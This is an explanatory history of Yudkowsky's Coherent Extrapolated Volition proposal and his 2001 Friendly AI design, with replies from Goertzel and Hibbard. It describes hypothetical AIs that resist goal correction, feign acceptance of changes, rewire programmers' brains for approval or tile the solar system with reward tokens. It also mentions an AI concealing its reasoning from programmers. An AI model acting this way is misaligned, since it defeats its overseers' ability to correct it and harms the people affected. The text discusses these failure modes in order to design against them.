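# Why Coherent Extrapolated Volition Was Proposed in 2004 and How It Departed from the 2001 Friendly AI Design

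## Friendly AI before 2004

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. According to Arbital's later reference entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the proposal suits only builders who are extremely confident that they can aim an AI at complicated targets.

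In 2004, Yudkowsky worried that programmers might write their own morality into an AI, that rival groups might fight over whose values it got, and that the moral mistakes of the present might become permanent. He had already published a design for a "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By this he meant an AI that benefits humans and continues to do so as it becomes far more capable than they are. The 2004 essay revised only what he called Friendliness, meaning what such an AI should aim at, and not the engineering that makes it aim there.

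### The belief that an AI would need no guidance

A few years earlier, Yudkowsky had thought that humans could let the AI decide what to aim at. In 1997, as a teenager, he worked out an argument for building a superintelligence as fast as possible. Most of his account of it comes from blog posts he wrote in September 2008, now on LessWrong.

Yudkowsky reconstructed his early argument for building a superintelligence in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). It started from the premise that nobody knows whether life has a meaning. If life has none, every outcome is worth the same and nothing anyone does makes things better or worse, so that possibility doesn't affect the decision. The expected worth of an action a is p·U(a) + (1 − p)·c, where p is the probability that life has a meaning, U(a) is the worth of a if it does, and c is the worth of everything if it doesn't. The difference between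 doing a and doing b is p·(U(a) − U(b)), because c cancels. So as long as p is above zero, people should act as if life had a meaning, even without knowing what it is. Since humans still disagree about what it is, the conclusion was that they should build something intelligent enough to find out.

He also responded to the fear that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. He argued that either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, or nothing is right, in which case building the AI can't be wrong.

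The cancelling is valid arithmetic whatever the value of c. Yudkowsky used zero, and remarked in 2008 that 100 would have cancelled just as well. The weak step is the assumption that a superintelligence that could find out what is right would also do it. He had been thinking of "should" as something that binds any mind that discovers it. Without noticing, he had equated what people mean by "right" with an argument that would move every possible mind. If the two were the same, programmers shouldn't give an AI a morality, since it would find a better one by itself. But if not, an AI could know everything humans believe about right and wrong and not be motivated by any of it.

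*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes Yudkowsky's first doubt, which came in 2000, when he was about twenty. He realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. On his own premises he could dismiss this, because in a meaningless world there is nothing especially right about respecting people's preferences. But people with that preference would have a reason to oppose his project and back one that respected their wish, and he found the idea of a fight over superintelligence unbearably stupid. One such person was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. So Yudkowsky began working on a fallback morality to write into the AI, in case superintelligences don't get their motives from pure logic. He later abandoned the theory that they do, but avoiding a fight was still among the purposes of his 2004 proposal.

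He gave up the old belief gradually. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he was still recommending Friendly AI as a precaution and was unsure whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. The idea of an optimization process, his term for anything that narrows the future to a small range of outcomes, changed his mind. Human intelligence and natural selection were two examples, and a device in a science-fiction story he was trying to write gave him another. In this view, an AI has a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes and a rule that scores the outcomes, and with a suitable rule it would steer toward any future. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed everyone and filled the reachable universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

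In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated this to late 2002 and said that it made him stop planning to write code until he knew how. *Creating Friendly AI* therefore falls between his first doubt and the full break. The two texts carry their own dates, but the dates of these events are less certain. Yudkowsky admitted that he wasn't sure of their order, let alone the years, and that he couldn't stand to reread his old writing. A reader who commented under one of the posts remembered most of it as happening about a year earlier.

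### From "Creating Friendly AI" to "Collective Volition"

Yudkowsky started the 2001 text in September 2000 as a small side paper to a longer work called "Coding a Transhuman AI". Eight months later the side paper was more than twice as long as the rest of the work. He released it for comment on 18 April 2001 with a message to fellow futurists, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), saying that this was not yet the official launch. A short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), appeared on KurzweilAI.net on 3 May. The Singularity Institute launched version 1.0 of the full text on 15 June.

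The next text, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was much shorter and not technical. Yudkowsky dated its contents to May 2004 and joked that they should hold until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He later added that the insight had taken two days. The essay was originally called "Collective Volition". He announced it under that title in June 2004 through the Foresight Institute (2004), a nanotechnology organisation, writing that if he heard no objections, he would assume that the entire human species was okay with it. The essay was on the wiki of SL4, a mailing list where he and others argued about superintelligence.

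It is hard to say exactly when the name changed from "Collective Volition" to "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", but the new name was in circulation by late 2005 and overlapped with the old one for a while. On 31 August 2005, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel still linked to the essay under its old name in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005). By 15 November, Michael Wilson (2005) was using both "CV" and "CEV" in a single message to the SL4 list. In December, Bill Hibbard, a critic of the Institute's work, still called his reply *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). In the replies of those years, both names refer to the same proposal.

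### Goals

Both texts depend on a few ideas about goals, which Yudkowsky set out in 2001. A goal system is the part of a mind that turns what the mind wants into what it does. The mind represents the world as it is and as it should be, and chooses the actions it predicts will lead from one to the other. Its actions therefore depend on its beliefs as much as on its aims. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and knows that water wets sponges will put the sponge in water. If it instead believes that fire wets sponges, it will set the sponge alight. A mind that wants a *burnt* sponge and believes that water burns things will also put the sponge in water, so the action alone doesn't show what a mind wants.

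A supergoal is something the mind wants for itself, while a subgoal is something it wants only as a means to a supergoal. A commuter, for example, wants to open the car door to get to work, and wants to get to work to earn money. In Yudkowsky's numerical example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of bringing about A inherits 83% of that difference, or 12.29. If A becomes less desirable, so does E, and if E stops leading to A, it loses this value. A supergoal doesn't lose its value this way because its value doesn't come from anything else. In chess, winning is the supergoal, and pieces and positions have value only because they help a player win.

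A utility function describes an agent's goals more compactly, as a rule that scores outcomes so that the agent can choose the action with the highest expected score. The 2001 goal system comes close to this. Yudkowsky regarded subgoals as a shortcut that an AI with enough computing power would not need, because it could predict how far each possible action would fulfil the supergoals.

In 2001 Yudkowsky could find no single level of the human mind at which to locate the supergoals, since a person's stated philosophy, their emotions, and pain and pleasure were all candidates. In June 2004 he told the SL4 list that humans aren't expected utility maximizers (Yudkowsky 2004). So nobody can simply read off a person's utility function and copy it into a machine, which partly explains why the 2004 proposal needs an elaborate procedure for finding out what people want.

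### Why not just restrain it?

The AI in both texts is a seed AI, one designed to improve its own code repeatedly until it exceeds human ability. In 2001, Yudkowsky's default scenario was that a single seed AI would very quickly become superintelligent and develop advanced nanotechnology, giving it, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world.

He defended planning for this with an analogy to a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A cautious designer of Friendly AI likewise assumes a powerful AI that goes from takeoff to superintelligence in weeks or hours, rewrites its own architecture without human help, and cannot be stopped by pulling the plug. Under these assumptions, any safeguard that relies on the AI being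 limited or believing something false may work for a while and then fail completely.

*What is Friendly AI?* makes a different argument, which would hold even for a weaker AI. An AI has no nature until somebody builds one, so the builders' job is to create a mind that wants the right things. The paper warns, "If the AI ever stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." It argues that people imagine safeguards as restraints on a hostile nature because stories about rebellious machines depict them that way.

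The argument from power depends heavily on how quickly an AI improves. Yudkowsky thought a fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, not only a worst case to plan for, and he referred readers to his *General Intelligence and Seed AI* for the reasons. Someone who expects slow improvement, with plenty of chances to switch the AI off, could accept everything else he wrote about goals and still see much less need to get it right the first time. In 2004 he still expected a fast takeoff and spent little time defending that view. The safeguards he described then are ones the AI applies to itself. If a young Friendly AI finds people's wishes too chaotic to predict, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

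### Content, acquisition and structure

If nobody can restrain an AI, the outcome depends on its goals. In 2001 Yudkowsky divided the problem of giving it good goals into three parts. *Content* is whatever lets the AI make a given decision correctly. *Acquisition* is its ability to learn what is right. *Structure* is the design that makes it want to learn and correct its content.

Yudkowsky thought that only structure was peculiar to Friendly AI. Content and acquisition resemble problems that AI researchers face anyway, namely how a machine gets, uses and corrects skills and beliefs. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure in absolute terms. But nobody can build an AI clever enough to be dangerous without first solving the general problem of learning, so a dangerous AI will be able to learn. It may not care to learn about its own goals, though, because intelligence alone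 doesn't supply that motivation.

*What is Friendly AI?* describes a self-modifying AI in a car factory whose supergoal, fixed and beyond doubt, is to paint cars green. When the factory decides that it wants red cars, the AI predicts that if the engineers change its supergoal, its future self will paint cars red, which is worse by its present standard. So it resists the change, even if it fully understands that the engineers have changed their minds. It also resists any attempt to make its goals open to correction, since that could lead to red cars too. An AI therefore has to be willing to accept correction before it is strong enough to refuse, and for this Yudkowsky wanted an AI that treats its own goals as guesses that might be wrong.

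He expected to need it, because he thought programmer error nearly certain. He argued that with a sound architecture, an error in content would be a small risk, since the AI would look for its own mistakes. Even an informal teacher who answered the AI's moral questions on gut instinct might end up with the same Friendly AI as an expert would, though he stressed that this was only a possibility. Without the architecture, he considered theorizing about content great fun but worse than useless. His provisional answer on content, which he called volition-based Friendliness, was that the AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, prevent them where it can, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. "Volition" there meant roughly what an individual wants or consents to, whereas in 2004 it came to mean what a person would choose if better informed and more thoughtful.

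### The ranking of 2004

The 2004 essay is about content, but Yudkowsky opened it by saying that content was not the main difficulty. He wrote that Friendly AI requires solving three problems, which he listed in order of theoretical difficulty.

The easiest of the three problems Yudkowsky described was keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself. This required "a well-specified abstract invariant", meaning something about the AI's aim that stays the same however much its code changes, and he called it relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The hardest problem was designing a framework for the invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species.

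Yudkowsky's two examples show how the hardest problem differs from choosing something nice. In one, the builders give the AI a reward button, which users press when it pleases them, and the AI may go on to fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers that represent its total reward. In the other, they train an AI to make humans smile, and it may acquire a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy, so it covers the solar system with those. Either AI could do this while still pursuing its goal, and the builders wanted decent things, pleased users and smiling people. The disaster comes from a gap between the goal the AI has and the goal its builders intended.

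He compared all this with the easier task of wiping out humanity. A team could do that by trying out possible designs until one starts improving itself, by using directed evolution, or by adding computing power, which he thought was no help at all in building a Friendly AI. Until the technical problems are solved, he argued, the intentions of the superintelligence's designer have no bearing on the outcome. He likened arguing about what it should want to planning the victory party before the revolution, and said people did so much of it because it was the easiest part to argue about.

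He still wrote the essay because he thought it his responsibility to describe what he would do if he solved the rest. He observed that most successful revolutions go on to fail at being nice. A team could raise the money, solve every technical problem and launch the first superintelligence, but the effort would be pointless if they had nothing good for it to do.

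## The 2001 design: goals the AI treats as uncertain

The AI in the car factory blocked every correction because it treated its goal as certain. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed external reference semantics, a design in which the AI treats its supergoals as uncertain guesses about something outside itself, as it does its beliefs about the rest of the world.

### Why a certain AI resists correction

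Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. If a programmer wants to delete G3, the AI will block the deletion. Without G3, its future self would pursue only G1 and G2, and the AI predicts that this would fulfil two of its three goals instead of all three.

An AI doesn't need a wish for independence or survival to resist changes to its goals. Yudkowsky mentioned one case in which it might give in. If someone threatens to destroy the AI unless it changes its goals, accepting the change may serve its current goals better than refusing, although pretending to accept would serve them better still if the AI thought it could get away with it.

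The same AI would not resist dropping a subgoal, because it values a subgoal only as long as the subgoal leads to a supergoal. The AI can even agree to this in advance, because it expects evidence against a subgoal S1 to turn up only if S1 really is useless. "Drop S1 if such evidence arrives" is therefore a good rule even while S1 looks worthwhile. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to hold its supergoals in the same way, which is possible only if there is something a supergoal can be wrong about.

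In December 2002 Yudkowsky repeated the point on the SL4 list, writing that a simple system trained by reward "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself. Hibbard, who did not see this resistance as a defect, replied that such a system would foresee which changes would harm its values and avoid them, and that this would lock it into serving human happiness. That is an advantage only if the builders defined happiness correctly before the system froze, and Yudkowsky's design was for builders who expect to get such things wrong.

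### "Love thy mommy and daddy"

Yudkowsky used four short dialogues to show what could go wrong. In each, a programmer tells an AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy," and the AI's first idea is to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

In the first dialogue, the programmer protests that this is not what "love" meant. The AI does not dispute this, but it carries on because revising its goals would make a universe full of copies less likely.

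The second AI is patched with a higher goal meant to make it accept corrections. It concludes that its real supergoal must be to maximize the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and it gives up the copies at once. Then it offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction and to convert galaxies into satisfied brains. The programmer objects that what matters is what people are satisfied *with*. The AI can see that the programmer dislikes the plan, but it replies that the rewiring will soon remove the dislike.

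This patch fails because it replaces one unquestionable goal with another. Any goal of the form "make the programmer approve" has the same problem, since a powerful enough AI can get the approval without doing anything to deserve it.

The third AI accepts correction properly. It uses causal validity semantics, the part of the 2001 design in which an AI judges its goals and code by whether they came about through sound causes. It understands its goals as the result of what a sane programmer wants, and takes the programmer's change of mind as a sign that the programmer has learned something. It agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the American Midwest while they were talking.

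The last AI also makes fuller use of external reference semantics, and its programmers have given it some cautionary rules and practice with earlier mistakes. It still thinks it should probably make the copies, but it knows that it might be wrong, as it has been before, and that a ten-second delay would do far less harm than accidentally obliterating the Midwest. So it asks the programmer, who says no. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to seek correction before acting, whereas an AI that only accepts correction when offered may act too early.

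### Goals as guesses about something outside

With external reference semantics, "Friendliness" refers to something external, and the AI's current description of it is a hypothesis that may be incomplete or false. The AI also believes that the programmers know about Friendliness. What they type results from what they know, so their sentences are evidence about Friendliness. The AI treats even a goal that a programmer writes directly into the system only as information that the programmer thinks the goal is correct.

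Yudkowsky's simplest example is a data-mining program for paying customers. The program tries to be efficient because efficiency helps it fulfil users' requests, and it fulfils requests because it is, say, 98% confident that doing so is Friendly. A customer might press a "happy user" button while the programmers type "You have been unFriendly". These signals don't contradict each other, because the button shows only that the program fulfilled a request. The remaining 2% of doubt leaves room to learn exceptions. For example, the program might come to predict that fulfilling a request from Saddam Hussein leads to something unFriendly.

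He warned that attaching probabilities to the supergoals would not be enough. Suppose an AI gives a goal a "probability" of 90% and lowers the number whenever someone types a certain word. If the number doesn't express a belief about anything, the AI behaves just like one that wants the goal with a strength of 90 and whose wants change when someone types that word. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he wrote. The typed word would be correct by definition, and the AI would have as much reason to control the typing as the AI in the dialogue had to rewire the programmer's brain.

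### What a programmer's sentence is worth

To show how the evidence works, Yudkowsky used Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a probability when new information comes in. Imagine 100,000 possible worlds that fit everything the AI knows so far. Some action X is Friendly in 90,000 of them, so the AI starts out 90% confident that X is Friendly. It also has expectations about what the programmers would say in each case, which divide the worlds as follows:

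| | They say "X is Friendly" | They say "X is unFriendly" | They say nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

When the AI hears one of these things, it discards every world in which it would have heard something else.

- If the programmers say "X is Friendly", 72,100 worlds remain and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them. The AI's confidence rises from 90% to 72,000 / 72,100, or 99.86%.
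- If they say "X is unFriendly", 9,009 worlds remain. The probability that X is unFriendly jumps from 10% to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.90%.
- If they say nothing, 18,891 worlds remain, and the probability that X is Friendly rises to 17,991 / 18,891, or 95.24%. Silence counts as slight approval because the AI expects programmers to speak up more often about bad things than about good ones.

So a single sentence can overturn a belief that the AI held with 90% confidence. This happens because the AI thinks the programmers would hardly ever condemn something Friendly, not because it was sure they would speak. By its estimate, they wrongly condemn X in only 9 of the 90,000 worlds where X is Friendly, or 0.01%. The size of the shift depends heavily on how reliable the AI thinks its programmers are. If it put their error rate at 1%, there would be 900 such worlds instead of 9, and hearing "X is unFriendly"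 would raise the probability that X is unFriendly to only 9,000 / 9,900, or about 91%.

Yudkowsky had used the same numbers earlier in the text, for an AI that wonders whether curiosity leads to discoveries. He admitted there that he had made them up, although he chose the proportions deliberately. Reusing them fits the design, since the AI is supposed to learn about right and wrong by the same kind of inference it uses for facts.

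### Three ways to represent a goal

Whether any of this works depends on what the AI takes itself to be aiming at. Yudkowsky distinguished three possibilities.

If an AI aimed at *the content of its concept of Friendliness*, whatever that content was, it could replace the content with something easier to achieve and still meet its goal. Yudkowsky called this a wireheading failure, meaning that the indicator of success has replaced success.

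Or the AI might aim at *a particular description*, such as "fulfil requests, don't violate volitions". Swapping the content no longer helps the AI, because it judges the result by the description it has now. But for the same reason, it will resist when the programmers try to improve the description. The AI with goals G1, G2 and G3 has the same problem.

Finally, the AI might aim at *the thing its goal description refers to*, while believing that the description is, say, 92% likely to be right. Only an AI of this kind has external reference semantics. Editing its own concept of the goal would be useless, just as changing its concept of the sky from blue to green would not change the sky. It can accept a better description from the programmers, since that helps it hit the same target.

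Yudkowsky argued that an AI can aim at external things even though it has only its own thoughts to work with, because an ordinary thought about the sky is already about the sky. The AI needs an extra thought only when it considers its *concept* of the sky. The design just requires that it can tell the two apart and apply different rules to them.

The comparison with the sky has a weakness. An AI that confuses its thoughts with the world will eventually make a false prediction. If it believes that a hot stove is cool, for example, its sensors will show that the stove is hot. The AI has no sensor for Friendliness, and in the simple version of the design, its only evidence about Friendliness comes through the programmers.

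### Why uncertainty keeps the AI listening

Suppose a future has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. If we ignore the possibility that the future is Friendly even though the description is wrong, its chance of being Friendly is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A future with only a 60% chance of fitting the description has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 chance. The first future is 1.5 times as likely to be Friendly whether or not the AI doubts the description, so in most choices the doubt cancels out and the AI acts as if it were certain.

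The doubt no longer cancels out when an action affects what the AI can learn. If the AI cuts itself off from the programmers, even a future that fits its description perfectly has only a 90% chance of being Friendly. If it stays in contact, it may find out what is wrong with the description and try to gain the remaining 10%. To have a reason to stay in contact, it only needs to believe that knowing more about its goals would make it more likely to achieve them, even if it doesn't yet know what the description gets wrong.

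A less sophisticated AI can reach the same conclusion by going through the cases. If it thinks Friendliness is either X or Y, then whichever is true, it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50% chance if it doesn't.

The AI therefore has no separate goal of obeying its programmers. Yudkowsky rejected such a goal because it would fail in the same way as the patch in the dialogue. The AI listens to its programmers because doing so helps it move towards a target it doesn't yet know precisely. When a programmer deletes G3, the AI now treats the deletion as evidence that G3 was a mistake, and it would expect to do worse by its own standard if it kept G3.

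The AI also has a reason to be open about its thoughts. It wants its programmers to find its errors, and they can correct only the errors they can see, so hiding its thinking would work against its own goal. Yudkowsky admitted that concealment would be the Friendly course if the programmers were badly mistaken and about to make the AI worse, and that the AI might not be able to tell from its own reasoning whether it or the programmers were wrong. He still wanted a young AI to be open, because he thought a failure in the AI was both more likely and more disastrous than a failure in its programmers. This argument depends largely on the AI being young.

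Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics were simple enough to build into any existing AI that stores its goals as explicit statements. He also thought an AI needs them as soon as it can resist changes to its supergoals, or can work out that it should resist them.

### Where the programmers' word runs out

The AI believes the programmers partly because they have told it that they are reliable. Yudkowsky called this circularity real and irreducible, but not fatal. Telling an AI that you are reliable does no harm if it's true, and the AI can check whether it is. If the programmers say they are 95% sure of each of a hundred statements, about 95 should be right. If one in five of the statements they call 99% certain is wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as "80%", and further exaggeration won't win the trust back. Such checks are easiest for ordinary facts, and a good record on those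 is only indirect evidence that the programmers are right about Friendliness.

The circularity also limits how much the AI can trust its programmers. If a mature AI reads the Internet, learns something about human nature, and decides there is a 0.2% chance that its programmers are deeply deluded about their own reliability, nothing they tell it can make it more than 99.8% confident, because deluded programmers would also insist that they were trustworthy. Writing "trust the programmers" into the source code doesn't help, since the AI will eventually realize who wrote the code. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody can force a reasonably intelligent mind to trust anyone absolutely.

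A deliberate lie by the programmers would be worse than any number of honest mistakes. An honest mistake about one question needn't affect the methods they gave the AI for catching mistakes, so the AI can use those methods to find it. But programmers who lie about one question may have lied about the methods too, "right down to the last line of source code". If the lie concerned something basic to the goal system, the AI might have to throw out nearly everything it had learned.

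An AI might also trust its programmers very little without its behavior revealing this. If it gives their statements a 1% chance of being right but has no other evidence about Friendliness, it will act as if it believed them. Its distrust would become a problem when it found another source of evidence.

A sufficiently intelligent AI would lose its incentive to keep its programmers talking. In the example with 100,000 worlds, the programmers' sentence changes the AI's mind because the AI didn't know which sentence was coming. A superintelligence that could predict everything its programmers would say would already have taken it into account, so hearing them say it would add almost nothing. Yudkowsky called the point where this happens the Bayesian Boundary. He didn't think an AI past it would have to ignore the programmers, and hoped it would act on whatever they would have said for good reasons.

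He therefore judged that external reference semantics would "not really" make a sudden leap to superintelligence safe. They would improve the odds compared with having nothing, but he still expected the AI to fail unless it got lucky. An AI that can doubt its goals may still be unable to doubt the structure of its goal system, and if the flaw is in that structure, knowing every sentence the programmers could ever say won't repair it. The design also leaves open where the programmers get their knowledge of Friendliness. Yudkowsky's remedy in 2001 was to have the AI learn the causes behind people's moral beliefs, which he called shapers, and to let it question its own design through causal validity semantics. In 2004 he relied on a prediction of what humanity as a whole would want.

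### Goertzel's objection

Hibbard thought it interesting that Goertzel had raised the opposite objection to his own system, that its values might drift instead of freezing. Goertzel was building an AI called Novamente, and in March 2002 he applied this worry to Yudkowsky's design. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, imagined an AI that rewrites itself to stay Friendly but makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. Its next rewrite then aims at the slightly wrong idea, and the errors may build up. He argued that a further goal of never changing its concept of Friendliness wouldn't prevent this, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from all the others, and self-modification changes the others. The best he could suggest, without claiming it was sure to work, was that the AI stay in regular contact with Friendly humans, since people who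 talk to each other tend to keep the same concepts.

In his May essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) added an argument about the structure of the goal system. He believed that minds tend to settle into a "dual network", in which the most abstract ideas are at the top of a hierarchy and have the most control. Yudkowsky had put a concrete value, being good to humans, at the top and derived everything else from it. Goertzel thought this was backwards and that a self-modifying AI would eventually overturn it.

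Goertzel wanted abstract values at the top, such as creating new patterns and preserving valuable old ones. He called these "Easy" because a programmer can define them mathematically. He called concern for life and for the happiness of others "Hard" because a young AI has no concept of either and must learn them from teachers. In Novamente, fulfilling the Easy values would raise the activity of a component called the PleasureNode, and teachers would raise it directly to reward the Hard ones. He thought the Easy values were more likely to last, but said the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival".

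This alternative has an obvious problem, because an AI whose simplest goal is to satisfy its PleasureNode, and whose teachers can stimulate that node directly, looks a lot like the AI with a reward button that Yudkowsky would warn about in 2004. Goertzel called the dual network a hypothesis and his remarks "speculations and intuitions", and said that nobody had the science to estimate how likely a self-modifying AI was to lose its Friendliness. By Goertzel's account, Yudkowsky's intuition was that the chance was fairly low, while Goertzel's was that it was extremely high.

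Yudkowsky replied to both arguments on the SL4 list. Goertzel had compared goal systems to the weather, whose stability people had misjudged until they learned about chaos. On 3 May, Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI makes choices and should be a mind trying to improve itself. If an observer saw only complex dynamics in the finished system, he argued, the builders would have failed. He wrote that people who think of self-improvement as random drift won't look for the forces that make it something else.

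Three days later, Yudkowsky (2002) responded to the hierarchy in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, which he said was not a complete commentary. He thought Goertzel had confused two kinds of structure. Concepts may run from abstract to concrete, but goals depend on which events lead to which others, so the final goal need not be the most abstract concept. People's goals mostly involve moderately abstract concepts that they can still picture. Much of Friendliness seemed to him to be of that kind, and he saw no great difficulty in stabilizing even a very abstract goal as long as the AI kept getting feedback on it, if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

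The reply about abstraction seems right, since Goertzel's case rests almost entirely on a conjecture about how minds organize themselves. The drift argument is harder to dismiss. As Goertzel described it, the AI's latest idea of Friendliness becomes its goal, which external reference semantics should prevent. An AI that aims at what the description refers to would regard a drifting description as an error and want to fix it. But to fix it, the AI needs outside evidence, and its belief that the programmers can supply that evidence might drift too. The yes/no button helps only while the AI cares about the answer and can't predict it.

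In a 2020 blog post, *Approximate Goal Preservation Under Recursive Self-Improvement*, Goertzel tentatively concluded that the goals of an extremely powerful AI that has rewritten itself many times might stay roughly the same in spirit after all, a conclusion he called "not entirely reassuring." In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he proposed giving such systems metagoals, which are goals about how their own goals may change.

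## The 2004 procedure, step by step

In the simple version of the 2001 design, the AI learned what was Friendly from its programmers. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it instead predict what the people it affected would decide if they were better informed and more thoughtful. The AI would act on its prediction only where enough people agreed.

### Fred and the boxes

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in A, so he asks for A, but it is in B. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of A his decision. Fred's volition is box B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

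Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred could advise him to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him be disappointed so that he chooses more carefully next time. These options leave Fred very different amounts of control. But a helper who gives him A because he asked for it, and sees no problem, hasn't helped him.

Yudkowsky gave four explanations of what is wrong with giving Fred box A. Fred would be happier opening B, he would later wish he had chosen B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" and asked for A only because he guessed wrong, and he would have chosen B if he had known one simple fact. All four favor B, but they could give different answers if the helper could rewire Fred to love empty boxes, as an AI in one of the 2001 dialogues offered to rewire its programmer. The 2004 definition relies mostly on what the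 present Fred would choose if he knew more, which rewiring him afterwards doesn't change.

On 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that an AI whose goal is to satisfy people's utility functions would have the same loophole. He wanted the AI to treat its own decision process as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide. He preferred "decide" to "want" because it covers more, such as the choice between looking for the best possible outcome and settling for one that is good enough, which is hard to express as a utility function.

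The boxes are an easy case because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the real one. Yudkowsky then asked what Fred's volition would be on the question "What should the code of a Friendly AI look like?" In this version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. He would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. He would probably write a different AI depending on how those years went, and today's Fred might not recognize any of the people he could become. Even so, some of his present wishes bear on the question. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build an AI that turns the solar system into paperclips.

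To work out Fred's volition, the AI uses a procedure that Yudkowsky called a dynamic. It starts with a model of Fred's mind, perhaps a complete readout of his brain, adds what the AI knows about the world, and estimates what he would choose. A procedure could be called a volition-extrapolating dynamic without actually extrapolating volition. Yudkowsky considered it hopeless to write a real one as an ordinary computer program, so the builders would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

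Yudkowsky wanted the AI to model each person's mind in enough detail to estimate what would happen if that person gained new knowledge, thought for a year, or grew up for another fifty years. He was answering a reader who asked whether the AI would instead extend trends in human opinion into the future. Nobody would have to put a real person through these changes. They only define the fact that the AI is trying to estimate, and he wanted the question to be one that ordinary reasoning from evidence could answer.

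### A warning for humans

Yudkowsky didn't want people to treat one another this way. In his view, someone helping a friend shouldn't guess at the friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. People guess too unreliably, and evolution has made them too eager to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. Society makes exceptions, such as for parents and their children.

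But Yudkowsky thought that a machine able to grant any wish needs other precautions. Suppose a genie tries to explain to Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred indignantly orders it to stop arguing and obey. If the genie then kills Fred by granting the wish, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and the genie shooting him.

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel wrote that he would be extremely wary of any being that worked out his extrapolated volition, told him it was what he really wanted and tried to impose it on him, and he supposed that most people would feel the same. Yudkowsky had some sympathy for this. In his post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called himself strongly individualistic and recalled that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. So whether his proposal is acceptable depends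 a lot on how far the AI may go beyond what people say they want, and on how much agreement it needs before it acts.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

In the essay, Yudkowsky defined coherent extrapolated volition in what he called poetic terms, as "our wish" under a series of conditions. He then explained each phrase.

The AI should predict what people would wish if they *knew more*. Yudkowsky again used the example of Fred and the diamond, but added a more stubborn Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find A empty. Yudkowsky called this Fred's volition on the problem muddled.

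*Thought faster* covers what people would want if they had reasoned for longer. Someone might want to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought they would see and prefer a simple way that uses three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extended the phrase to include thinking smarter, as a person with more neurons might.

Yudkowsky illustrated *were more the people we wished we were* with a planned murder. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. If the AI could look inside Fred's mind, it would find that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate anyone. This hope would grow stronger over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at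 his earlier self. Yudkowsky therefore left the murder out of Fred's volition. He used "human" for what people are and "humane" for what people, being human, wish they were.

Goertzel rewrote the story with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy, but the AI discovers that she reminds him of his mother. It predicts that a Fred without this unconscious attraction would be disgusted with his earlier self, and concludes that marrying Susie is not part of his volition. The reasoning is the same, but the conclusion is much harder to accept. Readers probably accept the original conclusion partly because the murder is wrong whatever Fred wants. In both stories, the AI has to let one part of Fred's mind overrule another. Even Arbital's entry on the proposal concedes that this raises questions about which parts of a person should control which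 others.

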